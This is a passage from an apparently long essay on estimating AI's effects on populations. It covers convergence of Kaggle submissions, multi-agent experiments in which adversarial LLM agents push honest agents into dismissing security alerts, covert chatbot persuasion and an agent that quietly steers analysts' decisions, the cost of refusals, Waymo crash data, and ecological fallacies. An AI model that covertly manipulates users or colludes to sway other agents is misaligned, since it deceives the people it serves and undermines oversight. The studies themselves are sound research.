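After ChatGPT's release, the average distance between submissions' text, which was about 0.78, began to fall by 0.0017 a month relative to the earlier trend. The estimated change for approach was −0.0007 a month and was not statistically significant. The convergence in text was largest in variable names and routine steps such as loading data and drawing charts. Calls to machine-learning algorithms did not become more alike. The pattern also held among contestants who had taken part before ChatGPT existed, so an influx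 of new users of AI does not explain it.

The evidence that approaches stayed diverse is good but not conclusive. The 95% interval for the monthly change in approach diversity runs from −0.0021 to +0.0006, so it includes a decline as fast as the one in text. A second measure, which estimates the number of independent ways submissions differ, gives stronger support because it fell clearly for text but did not fall for approach. However, contests with more signs of AI use had slightly more similar approaches, and this association was about half as strong as the one for text.

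Burtch suggests that choices stay diverse when people make them themselves and converge when people leave them to the model. For example, a contestant may specify an algorithm but leave the random seed to the model. Dong and Yakura's results fit this explanation, since variety fell most when writers left the ideas to the model. The explanation also implies that approaches could converge later if people come to trust the model with larger decisions. This may be less likely on Kaggle than elsewhere, because its contestants win by finding something that others have missed.

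Thejaswi and colleagues model how far writers' styles might converge. In one version, each writer ends up mixing their preferred style with the AI model's style. If every writer gives the AI model a weight of $\lambda$, the difference between any two writers shrinks to $1-\lambda$ of its original size, so a weight of 0.6 leaves 40% of it. Retraining the shared AI model on its users' writing changes the style they converge on, but not how close together they end up. AI models personalized to each writer can preserve more variety. The researchers also show that writers may conform more than is best for the group, because each ignores how their own distinctiveness benefits others. They used only synthetic data in their tests, so the results don't show how much variety real writers will lose.

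Greater similarity in people's work can be harmless or even useful. A common coding style can make programs easier to read, and a popular random seed does no damage for most purposes. The danger is greater when people converge on something that can fail, such as a software library with a security flaw. Each recommendation to use the library might pass a reasonable test, but together the recommendations leave thousands of programs with the same weakness.

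### Populations of AI agents

AI agents are models that carry out tasks over a series of steps, often with access to tools. When several work together, one agent's output becomes another's input, and the group can behave differently from any of its members alone.

In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, Magistrali and Shani (2026) studied this with groups of 12 agents, all running the small open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each agent played a security analyst who had to escalate an alert for human review or dismiss it as harmless. In every round, the software drew 12 random pairs. Each agent chose without seeing its partner's current choice, then stored the result in a memory of its last five encounters. Agents were told they would gain 100 points for matching their partner and lose 50 for differing.

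Two of the alerts described nearly identical, apparently routine backups, but in the first a minor log entry was missing, and in the second the entry had arrived late and was in order. Agents on their own dismissed the first alert with a probability of 39% and the second with 34%, averaged over both orders of the answer options. In groups, agents dismissed the first about 26% of the time and the second about 54%.

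Differences in the test settings do not explain this reversal. If the individual tests had used the same answer order and randomness setting as the group runs, the figures would have been about 36% and 25%, so an agent on its own would still have been more likely to dismiss the first alert. An individual test measures how an agent behaves with an empty memory, but its behavior in a group also depends on how it responds to what others have done.

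The researchers then replaced some of the agents with adversaries that always chose to dismiss. They forecast the effect from the behavior of honest groups, before running the attack:

1. Use the logs of honest groups to calculate $g(d)$, the average probability that an agent dismisses the alert when $d$ of its five remembered partners did so.
2. Suppose that honest agents dismiss at a rate $m$ and that $k$ of the $N$ agents are adversaries. The chance that a remembered choice is a dismissal is then about $\phi = [k + (N-k)m]/N$.
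3. Average $g(d)$ over the memories that this chance would produce, treating the five entries as independent.
4. Find the rate $m$ that reproduces itself:

$$m = \sum_{d=0}^{5} \binom{5}{d}\, \phi^d (1-\phi)^{5-d}\, g(d)$$

With four adversaries and honest agents that dismiss 65% of the time, for example, about 77% of remembered choices are dismissals. For the alert with the late log entry, the forecasts were very close:

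| Adversaries among 12 agents | Forecast dismissal rate of honest agents | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59.9% | 60.6% |
| 4 | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| 5 | 68.0% | 68.5% |

The outcomes varied little, so always guessing 65% would also have come within 5 points each time, but with about five times the average error. The forecasting method also came within 5 points for groups of 24 and 48 agents, though it tended to predict slightly too many dismissals.

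The forecasts were much less accurate for the alert with the missing log entry. Honest agents dismissed that alert 58% of the time at the end of a 5-round attack, compared with a forecast of 43%, and 60% of the time at the end of a 30-round attack, compared with a forecast of 48%. A group's earlier behavior can predict its response to an attack, but forecasts that are accurate for one task may not be accurate for a similar one.

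The effects of an attack mostly wore off. For the alert with the late log entry, the researchers replaced six adversaries with new honest agents after either 5 or 30 rounds. In both cases, the average dismissal rate returned to about 53%, close to where it had started. Individual groups were less predictable. When the researchers removed the adversaries without replacing them, mass dismissal of the alert stopped within nine rounds in all four groups, but it recurred in each group about 50 rounds after the removal. Mass dismissal also occurred occasionally in groups that had never contained an adversary.

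Letting agents read one another's reasons seemed at first to be a good defense. In a further experiment, the researchers ran the same groups with and without six adversaries, and varied what agents could see of honest agents' explanations. They counted a group as captured if at least five of the same six honest agents dismissed the alert for three rounds in a row:

| Explanations shown | Dismissals without attack | Dismissals with attack | Groups captured under attack |
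|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9% | 69.9% | 6 of 6 |
| Genuine | 62.0% | 64.8% | 6 of 6 |
| Random words | 37.1% | 51.0% | 1 of 6 |

Genuine explanations cut the effect of the attack from 14 points to 3. But they also made agents more likely to dismiss the alert even when there was no attack, so the groups were closer to capture before an attack began. An evaluator who looked only at the attack's effect would have chosen a defense that left every group captured.

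Agents were much harder to sway when a clear rule applied. The researchers wrote another alert, which a stated policy required agents to escalate, and an agent on its own dismissed it less than 0.2% of the time. In groups with six adversaries, honest agents dismissed it 1.1% of the time when the adversaries gave no reasons and 4.9% when they gave reasons. The results on ambiguous alerts do not imply that a few bad agents can easily persuade the rest to break an explicit rule. All the group experiments used one small model, and the points for agreement directly encouraged conformity.

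*Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) reviews other experiments that found group effects without adversaries. In one (Ashery and colleagues, 2025), groups of agents settled on shared conventions through repeated interactions, with no central authority, and developed collective biases that the agents did not show individually. In another, agents in a simulated market learned to divide it among themselves and keep profits above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to collude. Testing a single agent for bias or willingness to collude could miss both outcomes.

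Safety instructions may also have unexpected effects in groups. In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, Fukui (2026) simulated ten agents in a residential facility where an authority figure becomes increasingly coercive. Fukui instructed none, some or all of the agents to refuse harmful demands and protect vulnerable people, and measured "collective pathology" with an index that rises with sexual content and private thoughts and falls with protective statements. As the share of instructed agents went from none to all, the index fell from 1.27 to −1.22 in English but rose from −0.52 to 1.00 in Japanese.

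Fukui's explanation is that about 89% of protective statements in Japanese appealed to group harmony without challenging particular acts, compared with 41% in English. A developer who tested the instruction only in English would not see the reversal.

However, this is weak evidence that the instruction made the Japanese groups less safe. The index relies on keywords and counts private thoughts as a sign of withdrawal. Late in the scenario, when the authority enforced silence, 74% of agents in fully instructed Japanese groups refused, compared with 52% in groups without the instruction. The study was exploratory, with 15 runs for each combination of language and share of instructed agents. A follow-up with three models found that the Japanese reversal depended on the model, while the benefit in English did not. The study also did not compare the groups with agents acting alone, so its results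 cannot separate the effect of being in a group from the effect of language.

### How well simulated populations match real ones

Simulations let researchers change one condition at a time and repeat the same attack, which is rarely possible in a live deployment. Pierucci and colleagues require that a simulation used to explain group behavior produce the behavior, identify the process behind it, and agree with evidence from real systems. The experiments described here do well at producing the behavior and make some progress on identifying the process, but none has met the requirement to agree with real evidence. A mismatch with real data could mean that the simulation left out an important condition or that something else influenced the real system.

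Simulations of human users are also limited because models vary less than people. Dong and Yakura gave three models the backgrounds of their real participants and the same metaphor-writing task. Every simulated group was less diverse than every human group, including the people who had received their ideas from AI. The most diverse model reached 75.3% of the diversity of people working without AI. Having the models write in the participants' native languages helped but did not close the gap. Increasing the randomness of the answers brought one model closer to the human range, but 14.3% of its words were then gibberish.

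A simulation with such uniform users could overestimate how strongly people's errors are correlated and miss the unusual users who account for many rare failures. Giving the simulated users more detailed biographies may not solve this, since those Dong and Yakura used already included age, education, ethnicity and first language.

Simulated agents are a closer match for deployed agents, because both are language models. But deployed agents may use larger models, keep longer memories, have different tools and communicate only with certain others, and any of these differences could change how they respond to one another. Magistrali and Shani tried to extend their work to models from the Qwen, Gemma and Phi families, but those models' answers to the same alerts varied too little to calibrate a forecast. The researchers warn against taking this as a sign that the models are immune to influence.

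The forecasting method needs only logs of ordinary interactions, which a company that runs many agents may already have. The company could calculate $g(d)$ for its own agents and tasks, forecast the effect of a few compromised agents, and check the forecast by adding harmless test agents to a small part of the system. Because the forecasts had large errors on the alert with the missing log entry, the company would have to repeat the check for each important kind of task.

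## When failures in tests cause little harm in the population

A bad answer does harm only if a real user runs into the situation that triggers it, acts on the answer, and ends up worse off than they would have been without the system. People who see a model give bad answers in a test, or read a news story about one terrible conversation, can therefore overestimate how many people the system is hurting.

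Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to 20% of test prompts of a certain kind, and it has 10 million conversations a month. With invented numbers for the steps in between:

| Step | Share | Cases left |
|---|---|---|
| The user makes this kind of request | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| The answer is dangerous | 20% | 200 |
| The user acts on it | 10% | 20 |
| Nobody corrects the mistake in time | 50% | 10 |
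| The user would have been fine without the system | 60% | 6 |

Applying the 20% failure rate to all conversations would give two million cases instead of six. The rate may itself be too high for real requests, since developers often choose test prompts that are likely to cause failures.

Six cases may still be too many if each is a death. The estimate is also fragile, because an error in any share carries through to the result. Each share has to describe the people who got through the previous step. Users in a crisis may be far more likely to act on a bad answer than paid volunteers in an experiment, so an evaluator can't simply use the 10% from a study of volunteers.

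### Whether people act, and how long effects last

People sometimes ignore advice even when they like it. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person and some with nobody. Neither kind of advice changed what people decided. But with at most about 150 people in each group, the experiment would probably have missed an effect of 0.2 standard deviations.

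In other experiments, AI did change behavior. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizable effects on political behavior. *What Would Jeeves Do?* (Gorodnichenko and Heil, 2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans and found that up to five minutes of conversation with an AI about inflation changed how people's expectations affected their planned and actual spending. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, most people reported following a chatbot's personal advice. Evaluators can't assume that a fixed share of users won't act on advice, so they have to measure that share for each kind of advice.

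Much of a conversation's effect on opinions fades with time. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of a political conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. If the effect faded at a steady rate, about 80% of it would remain from one week to the next. A year of weekly conversations would then have about five times the effect of one conversation, rather than 52 times.

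Other influences can also reverse an effect. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had language models argue for conspiracy theories with people who were unsure about them. The participants' belief rose, and later corrections brought it back down. But the researchers supplied those corrections, and someone misled in ordinary use may never come across one.

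### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Political persuasion is a good test of how far experimental results carry over to ordinary use. There is strong experimental evidence that AI can persuade people. Hackenburg and colleagues analyzed 18,978 conversations and found that AI was more persuasive than canvassers and world championship debaters. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports experiments with 19,145 people in which leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements.

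In most such experiments, the researchers assign people to a conversation in which the AI openly argues for a position. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tried something closer to ordinary use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three conditions:

- a chatbot that covertly argued against the person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally
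- an unmodified chatbot
- an unmodified chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation

Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

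In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) distinguish whether people receive a message from whether they accept it. The average effect on a population is the share of people reached times the average effect on those people. An open conversation that moves opinion by 21 points would have to reach only about 5% of users to match the covert chatbot's average effect of 1 point, or about 9% if the effects are measured in standard deviations. So the danger from open persuasion depends heavily on how many people a campaign can get to talk to its chatbot.

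Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if AI persuasion were as powerful as the experiments suggest, its effects should be visible by now, since every campaign and intelligence agency can use it. This is a reasonable argument against huge effects, but a shift of one percentage point would be very hard to spot in election results. It would still matter, because one percent of 100 million users is a million people. Rose makes this argument about small shifts in whole populations.

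The estimate is not very precise either. If the three groups were the same size, a simple comparison of two group averages would have a standard error of about 0.04 standard deviations, slightly more than the covert effect. Adjusting for people's original opinions would reduce the standard error.

The experiment also covered only one economic policy and lasted only eight weeks. People may have firmer opinions on a policy than on whether a symptom is serious, and some topics come up far more often in chatbot conversations. Covert influence can be very strong when people delegate work. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference to analyze data with an AI agent. For each of several decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favor, without the specialists' knowledge. On the analytical decisions, they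 chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When asked to justify their choices, only 15% mentioned the agent.

Covert influence can be wrong even if it changes no one's mind. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A chatbot that secretly argues against its users' views deceives all of them, including those who don't change their minds. Measuring only changes in opinion misses this deception, and a developer has good reason to prohibit the practice whatever its measured effect.

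### Net harm and the alternative

The net harm of a system is the harm that occurs with it minus the harm that would occur without it:

$$H_{\text{net}} = H_{\text{with}} - H_{\text{without}}$$

A negative value means the system prevents more harm than it causes. The second term depends on what people would do without the system, which no test of it can measure.

Suppose that 100,000 people with early signs of a serious illness ask a chatbot whether to see a doctor, and they all follow its advice. It wrongly tells 2% of them to wait, so 2,000 people delay treatment. With invented numbers for two alternatives:

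| Without the chatbot, people would | Delays without it | Delays with it | Net harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the web or do nothing (5% delay) | 5,000 | 2,000 | −3,000 |
| Call a nurse (0.5% delay) | 500 | 2,000 | +1,500 |

The chatbot and its transcripts are the same in both rows. If some people would otherwise search the web and others would call a nurse, the chatbot reduces delays as long as fewer than two thirds would have called.

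Even in the first row, the chatbot harms people who would otherwise have been fine. If its mistakes are unrelated to what each person would have done alone, 1,900 people delay because of the chatbot, while 4,900 see a doctor because of it. News stories and complaints will be almost entirely about the 1,900, because their transcripts show what went wrong, while most of the 4,900 will never know that the chatbot made a difference.

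### The cost of refusing to help

When a chatbot refuses a question, the user does whatever they would have done without it. If the chatbot refused half of these questions at random, its recorded failures would fall from 2,000 to 1,000. But if the other 50,000 people searched the web or did nothing, 2,500 of them would delay, and the total would rise to 3,500. If they called a nurse instead, only 250 would delay, and the total would fall to 1,250. A test that counted every refusal as safe would record an improvement in both cases.

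In experiments by Costello and colleagues, the same models that promoted conspiracy theories could also talk people out of them, and large drops in belief were more common than large increases. This suggests that a model that refused to discuss conspiracy theories at all would lose the benefit of talking people out of them. A narrower safeguard, instructing the models to provide only accurate information, made them far less effective at promoting conspiracies.

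Delaying a whole product is a larger version of the same choice. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several American cities, cites a RAND Corporation study that used a model to compare releasing driverless cars when they are only marginally safer than human drivers with waiting years for much safer ones. It found that releasing them earlier could prevent more harm. The model assumes that the early cars are safer than human drivers, and Waymo benefits from the result.

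### Waymo's crashes and the human benchmark

Waymo has more data on that assumption than most AI developers have about their products. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had been in about 180 injury crashes (0.67 per million miles), 82% fewer than the roughly 1,020 (3.77 per million miles) that average human drivers would have had over the same distance. A newspaper could report on those crashes every week even though the cars had greatly reduced harm overall.

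Crashes need to be divided by miles driven because a growing fleet has more crashes even if its cars are getting safer. The rates being compared also need to use the same unit. A collision between two human-driven cars is one crash but two crashed vehicles. Waymo counts crashed vehicles for both its own cars and human drivers. Since an average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, comparing Waymo's crashed vehicles with human crashes would make human drivers look nearly twice as safe as they are.

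The benchmark comes from police reports on all drivers in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo weights it toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most, just as test results can be reweighted to match real traffic. It also raises the human crash rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without this correction, the reduction would be about 74%.

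The "all drivers" benchmark includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) objects in its title that this standard is too low. A stricter benchmark changes the result little in the one case with good data. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than all drivers and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars.

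Whether Waymo causes net harm depends on which trips it replaces. Replacing a train trip, for example, doesn't prevent a human driver's crash. At Waymo's crash rates, the service reduces injury crashes if more than about 18% of its miles replace average human driving. Waymo says it would have to increase total mileage by over 80% to cause a net increase in crashes, but this does not follow from its rates. Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to compare deaths.

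Waymo has an interest in these results, so independent analyses are important. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) did one, *Rise of the machines*, for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers. They read companies' reports of 736 crashes involving driverless or supervised cars from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. They answered yes or maybe for only 22%, so counting every incident would greatly overstate the danger. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's rate of these yes-or-maybe crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers. The institute's summary, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), adds that the rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure. The overall reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin the rate was 4% higher,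 based on a small sample.

This analysis reached its judgments independently, but it used mileage supplied by Waymo and crash reports written by the companies. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) shows how much the wording of such reports can matter. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle. A language model that processed the companies' descriptions produced the same result in only 7.

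Jang also found that about half of the driverless crashes involved a car with nobody inside to injure. Among the more serious crashes, 28% of those involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. The share was 44% for driverless cars with passengers, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags deploy even in empty cars, and that crashes that deployed an airbag also fell by 82%.

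### Why a good average does not excuse a fixable failure

On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company's cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones, and one had tried to pass police who were holding back traffic. The department called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped driving on freeways everywhere. It had already halted freeway rides in California once that year over safety problems. According to Fortune, Waymo said the incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. Carscoops, a car news site, reported that Waymo had also issued two safety recalls by the end of November, one of which had no fix yet.

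Waymo's 82% reduction covers only surface streets, so it isn't evidence that its cars are safe on freeways. Aguilar Prieto (2026) notes in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that the company offered freeway rides in just five of its 13 areas, so it has far less evidence about freeway driving.

A good freeway average helps to decide whether to have driverless cars at all, but not whether to fix a fault in them. That decision requires comparing the car with the same car after the repair. In the medical example, if an update could halve the chatbot's mistakes, keeping the old version would cause 1,000 avoidable delays, even if that version prevents 3,000 compared with searching the web. The case for repair is especially strong in software, where every copy has the same fault and one update can remove it from all of them.

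In the Governors Highway Safety Association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the association's head, Jonathan Adkins, complains that people expect driverless cars to be flawless but accept the human record. This is a fair objection to banning a safer system because of a few vivid incidents. Teoh and colleagues recall that two infamous crashes shut down the driverless programs at Uber and Cruise, though such events may not be representative. His objection is not an argument against repairs, however. Suspending a service during repairs also has a downside, because some passengers go back to human drivers, and without a freeway benchmark nobody can calculate whether California's ban prevented more crashes than it caused.

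## Errors in reasoning from individuals to groups and back

Arguments about AI's effects on society often rely on comparisons between groups, such as countries with more and less chatbot use, while most safety tests and experiments use data from individual conversations or users. Two variables that are strongly related at the group level can be unrelated, or related in the opposite direction, at the individual level, and vice versa.

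The ecological fallacy is inferring a relationship among individuals from a relationship among groups. If countries with more chatbot use were lonelier, for example, it would be a fallacy to conclude that chatbots make their users lonely. The atomistic fallacy, which some researchers call the individualistic fallacy, is the reverse inference, from individuals to groups. An example is arguing that a country would become less lonely if everyone had a chatbot, because people who get one feel less lonely. *Eight characteristics of rigorous multilevel implementation research* warns against both fallacies because the association between two variables may differ between individuals and groups.

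### Robinson's correlations

The sociologist William Robinson made the ecological fallacy widely known with *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950). Kurz (2019), in *Individuals are not small groups, II*, traces the idea to a 1939 paper by the psychologist E. L. Thorndike and the name to a 1958 paper by the sociologist Hanan Selvin.

Robinson used the US census of 1930 to study illiteracy. For individuals, he correlated each person's race or birthplace with whether that person was illiterate. For the 48 states and the Census Bureau's nine regions, he correlated percentages, such as the share of residents born abroad and the share who were illiterate. The correlations with illiteracy were:

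| | Individuals | States | Regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
| Being born abroad | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

Black people were more likely than white people to be illiterate (16% compared with 3%). The correlation between being Black and being illiterate is positive at every level, but it is nearly five times as strong among regions as among individuals. For birthplace, the correlation changes sign. About 10% of immigrants were illiterate, compared with 3% of people born in the US, yet states with more immigrants had less illiteracy, because immigrants had mostly settled where illiteracy was low. Someone who saw only the state figures might have concluded that immigrants were more literate than people born in the US.

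Group percentages don't show how many individuals have both traits. In New England, 76,000 of the 6.7 million residents aged 10 or over were Black, and 244,000 were illiterate. Those totals could be the same whether none of the Black residents were illiterate or all of them were. The actual number of Black residents who were illiterate was 4,000. The same correlation among groups is therefore compatible with many different correlations among individuals.

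An analyst can often get a stronger correlation just by using larger groups. Both of Robinson's correlations became stronger when he used regions instead of states, and he argued that merging small areas into larger ones generally has this effect.

### What individual data leave out

Robinson concluded that group correlations cannot substitute for individual ones. Many researchers went further and saw individual data as generally more truthful, an attitude that *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables* calls "individualistic primacy". Subramanian, Jones and colleagues (2009) reanalyzed the 1930 census in *Revisiting Robinson* to show that this view is also mistaken.

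They modeled the odds that a person was illiterate based on whether the person was a native-born white, a foreign-born white or Black, and whether the person's state had Jim Crow laws that segregated its schools. Illiteracy varied substantially between states even among people of the same race and birthplace, most of all among native-born whites. The racial and birthplace makeup of each state's population therefore could not alone explain the differences in illiteracy between states.

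Once the model allowed for differences between states, the relationship between individuals' illiteracy and their race or birthplace weakened considerably. Jim Crow education laws were strongly associated with illiteracy, especially among Black people. In an analysis of individuals alone, some of the difference between states would have appeared as a difference between races. States with these laws may also have been poorer or spent less on schools, so the association may overstate the laws' own effect.

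### Within-group and between-group parts

Robinson's paper contains a formula that connects the levels. Rearranged, it gives the correlation between $X$ and $Y$ among all individuals as a sum of two parts:

$$r = \eta_X\,\eta_Y\; r_{\text{between}} + \sqrt{1-\eta_X^2}\,\sqrt{1-\eta_Y^2}\; r_{\text{within}}$$

Here $r_{\text{between}}$ is the correlation among group averages, weighted by group size, and $r_{\text{within}}$ is the average correlation among individuals in the same group. $\eta_X^2$ and $\eta_Y^2$ are the shares of the variance in $X$ and $Y$, respectively, that lie between groups.

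Most variation between people is usually within groups. Suppose that 10% of the variance in each of two variables lies between groups, and that the correlation between the variables is 0.9 among group averages and 0.1 among individuals in the same group. The overall correlation is then 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. Averaging removes most of the variation between people, so a relationship that is weak among individuals can look nearly perfect among groups. If the correlation within groups were −0.1, the overall correlation would be zero, and the correlation among group averages would still be 0.9.

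### A model with both levels

A regression can include a person's own behavior and the average behavior of their group:

$$Y = a + b\,X + c\,\bar{X} + \text{error}$$

$X$ might be a person's weekly hours of chatbot use, $\bar{X}$ the average hours in their town, and $Y$ their loneliness. The coefficient $b$ compares people in the same town who use chatbots for different amounts of time. The coefficient $c$ compares people who use chatbots for the same amount of time but live in towns with different averages.

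Averaging the equation over everyone in a town turns $X$ into $\bar{X}$. The errors roughly cancel in a large town, which leaves

$$\bar{Y} = a + (b + c)\,\bar{X}$$

The slope among town averages is therefore $b + c$, which equals the individual slope $b$ only when $c = 0$. In 1978, the sociologist Glenn Firebaugh published the rule that group data give the right individual slope only if the group's average is unrelated to the outcome once the individual's own value is in the model.

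For example, suppose that $a = 3$, $b = -0.2$ and $c = +0.5$. In each of three equally large towns, half of the people use a chatbot for two hours a week less than the town's average and half for two hours more. With these invented numbers, loneliness scores are:

| Town | Average weekly use | Light users | Heavy users | Town average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 hours | 4.0 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| B | 4 hours | 4.6 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
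| C | 6 hours | 5.2 | 4.4 | 4.8 |

Within every town, heavier users are less lonely, by 0.2 points per hour of use. But towns with higher average use are lonelier, by 0.3 points per hour. An analyst who pooled everyone into one dataset would find no relationship. The pooled slope is $b + \eta_X^2\,c$, where $b$ is the within-town slope, $c$ is the between-town slope minus the within-town slope, and $\eta_X^2$ is the share of the variance in use that lies between towns. Here that share is 40%, so the pooled slope is −0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.

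All three slopes correctly describe the same people. The relationship disappears when the data are combined, which is a case of Simpson's paradox with towns as the subpopulations.

### Contextual effects and cross-level confounding

The regression does not explain why $c$ is positive. One possibility is a contextual effect, a form of interference between users in which the group's average itself changes people's outcomes. For example, if many people in a town spend their evenings with chatbots, clubs may close and people may invite each other out less, which would make everyone lonelier, including those who never use a chatbot.

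The other main possibility is cross-level confounding, where a cause that affects the whole town distorts the comparison. Perhaps town C's largest employer closed, and people lost the friends they used to see at work, became lonelier and turned to chatbots. Average use would then be a sign of the town's troubles and do no harm itself.

Suppose that $b$ is a true causal effect, so chatbot use really does help the person using it. The predicted changes in average loneliness among the people who cut their use by an hour a week are:

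| Who cuts their use | If $c$ is a contextual effect | If $c$ is confounding |
|---|---|---|
| One person | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Everyone in the town | −0.3 | +0.2 |

A campaign to reduce chatbot use would make the town less lonely under one explanation and lonelier under the other, although the survey data are the same under both. Comparing non-users across towns does not help, because they would be lonelier in heavy-use towns under either explanation. Researchers could measure suspected causes such as plant closures, or find towns where use changed for an unrelated reason. Randomizing whole towns would be the most convincing approach.

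The contextual effect can also cancel an individual benefit. In the earlier example of job applicants competing for a fixed number of interviews, $b$ is +8 percentage points and $c$ is −8. A trial within one town estimates only $b$, but a deployment's effect on the whole population depends on $b + c$ if $c$ is contextual.

Reporting errors can make $c$ look large when it is zero. *Bias magnification in ecologic studies* (Webster, 2007) gives an example with two groups in which an exposure raises everyone's risk by 70 percentage points. If the records misclassify a fifth of the exposed people and a fifth of the unexposed, the apparent effect shrinks to 31 points within one group and 20 within the other. But the misclassification also makes the groups' exposure rates look more alike without changing either group's average risk, so the apparent effect between groups grows to 117 points. Surveys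 that ask people to recall how much they use AI could produce the same pattern.

In the model, a town's average use also affects everyone equally. Morgenstern (1995) notes in *Ecologic Studies in Epidemiology* that this is wrong for vaccines, because people who are already immune gain nothing from immune neighbors. The risk equation then needs another term, the product of $X$ and $\bar{X}$. The equation for chatbots may need this term too, for example if club closures mainly hurt people who don't use chatbots.

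### Why adjusting for confounders may not be enough

Researchers usually deal with confounding by adjusting for other differences between people, such as age. Greenland and Morgenstern (1989), in *Ecological Bias, Confounding, and Effect Modification*, showed that such adjustment is harder when comparing groups. A trait can bias a comparison between groups even if it has no association with the exposure among individuals.

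Suppose retirees are two points lonelier than other people, but within each town they use chatbots as much as everyone else. Leaving out retirement would not bias a comparison of users in the same town. But if retirees make up 20% of town A and 50% of town C, they add 0.4 points to average loneliness in A and 1.0 in C. That 0.6-point difference would account for half of the gap between the two towns. Conversely, a trait that confounds comparisons within towns may cause no bias between them if it is equally common everywhere.

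Adjusting for each town's share of retirees removes the bias if retirement adds the same amount of loneliness in every town and chatbot use has the same effect everywhere. Otherwise, the adjustment may leave some of the bias or, as Morgenstern points out, even increase it. Researchers can't tell from group data alone whether these conditions hold. Greenland and Morgenstern found that standardizing the rates generally doesn't remove the bias either.

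Differences between groups in the size of an effect can cause severe bias by themselves. In another of Webster's examples, unexposed people in two groups have the same 10% risk. Exposure adds 10 percentage points in the first group and 50 in the second, so it is harmful in both. But 50% of the first group is exposed, compared with 40% of the second. The average risks are therefore 15% and 30%, and the group with more exposure looks safer.

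Webster also shows how a small individual bias can become a large group bias. Call the slope among all individuals $b_{\text{all}}$ and the slope among group averages $b_{\text{groups}}$. If the true effect $b$ is the same in every group, then

$$b_{\text{groups}} - b = M\,(b_{\text{all}} - b), \qquad M = \frac{\text{variance of } X \text{ among individuals}}{\text{variance of } X \text{ among group averages}}$$

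In Webster's example, two equally large groups have exposure rates of 40% and 60%, and their unexposed members have risks of 20% and 60% respectively. Exposure raises risk by 20 percentage points in both groups. Ignoring the groups and pooling all individuals gives an estimate of 28 points, a modest error. Comparing only the group averages gives 220 points, which is impossible for a difference in risk. The magnification factor $M$ is 25 because average exposure varies much less between the groups than exposure varies between individuals.

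For the three towns, $M$ is only 2.5. Webster notes that textbook examples, which usually divide people into exposed and unexposed, tend to exaggerate the magnification found in real studies.

An analyst can tell that an impossible result is wrong, but many biased results look plausible. Morgenstern reanalyzes the sociologist Émile Durkheim's figures on suicide in four groups of Prussian provinces between 1883 and 1890. Although a straight line relating the suicide rate to the share of Protestants fits almost perfectly, explaining 97% of the variation, it implies that Protestants killed themselves 7.6 times as often as other people. Durkheim's figures for individuals give a ratio of about two. One possible reason for the difference is a contextual effect, in which Catholics were more likely to kill themselves where they were a minority.

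### The Gallup survey on AI friendship

In November 2026 the polling company Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital published a survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. According to Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, 33% had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. This is a relationship among individuals, but the individuals come from very different countries. Several explanations fit it:

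- Lonely young people turn to AI for company.
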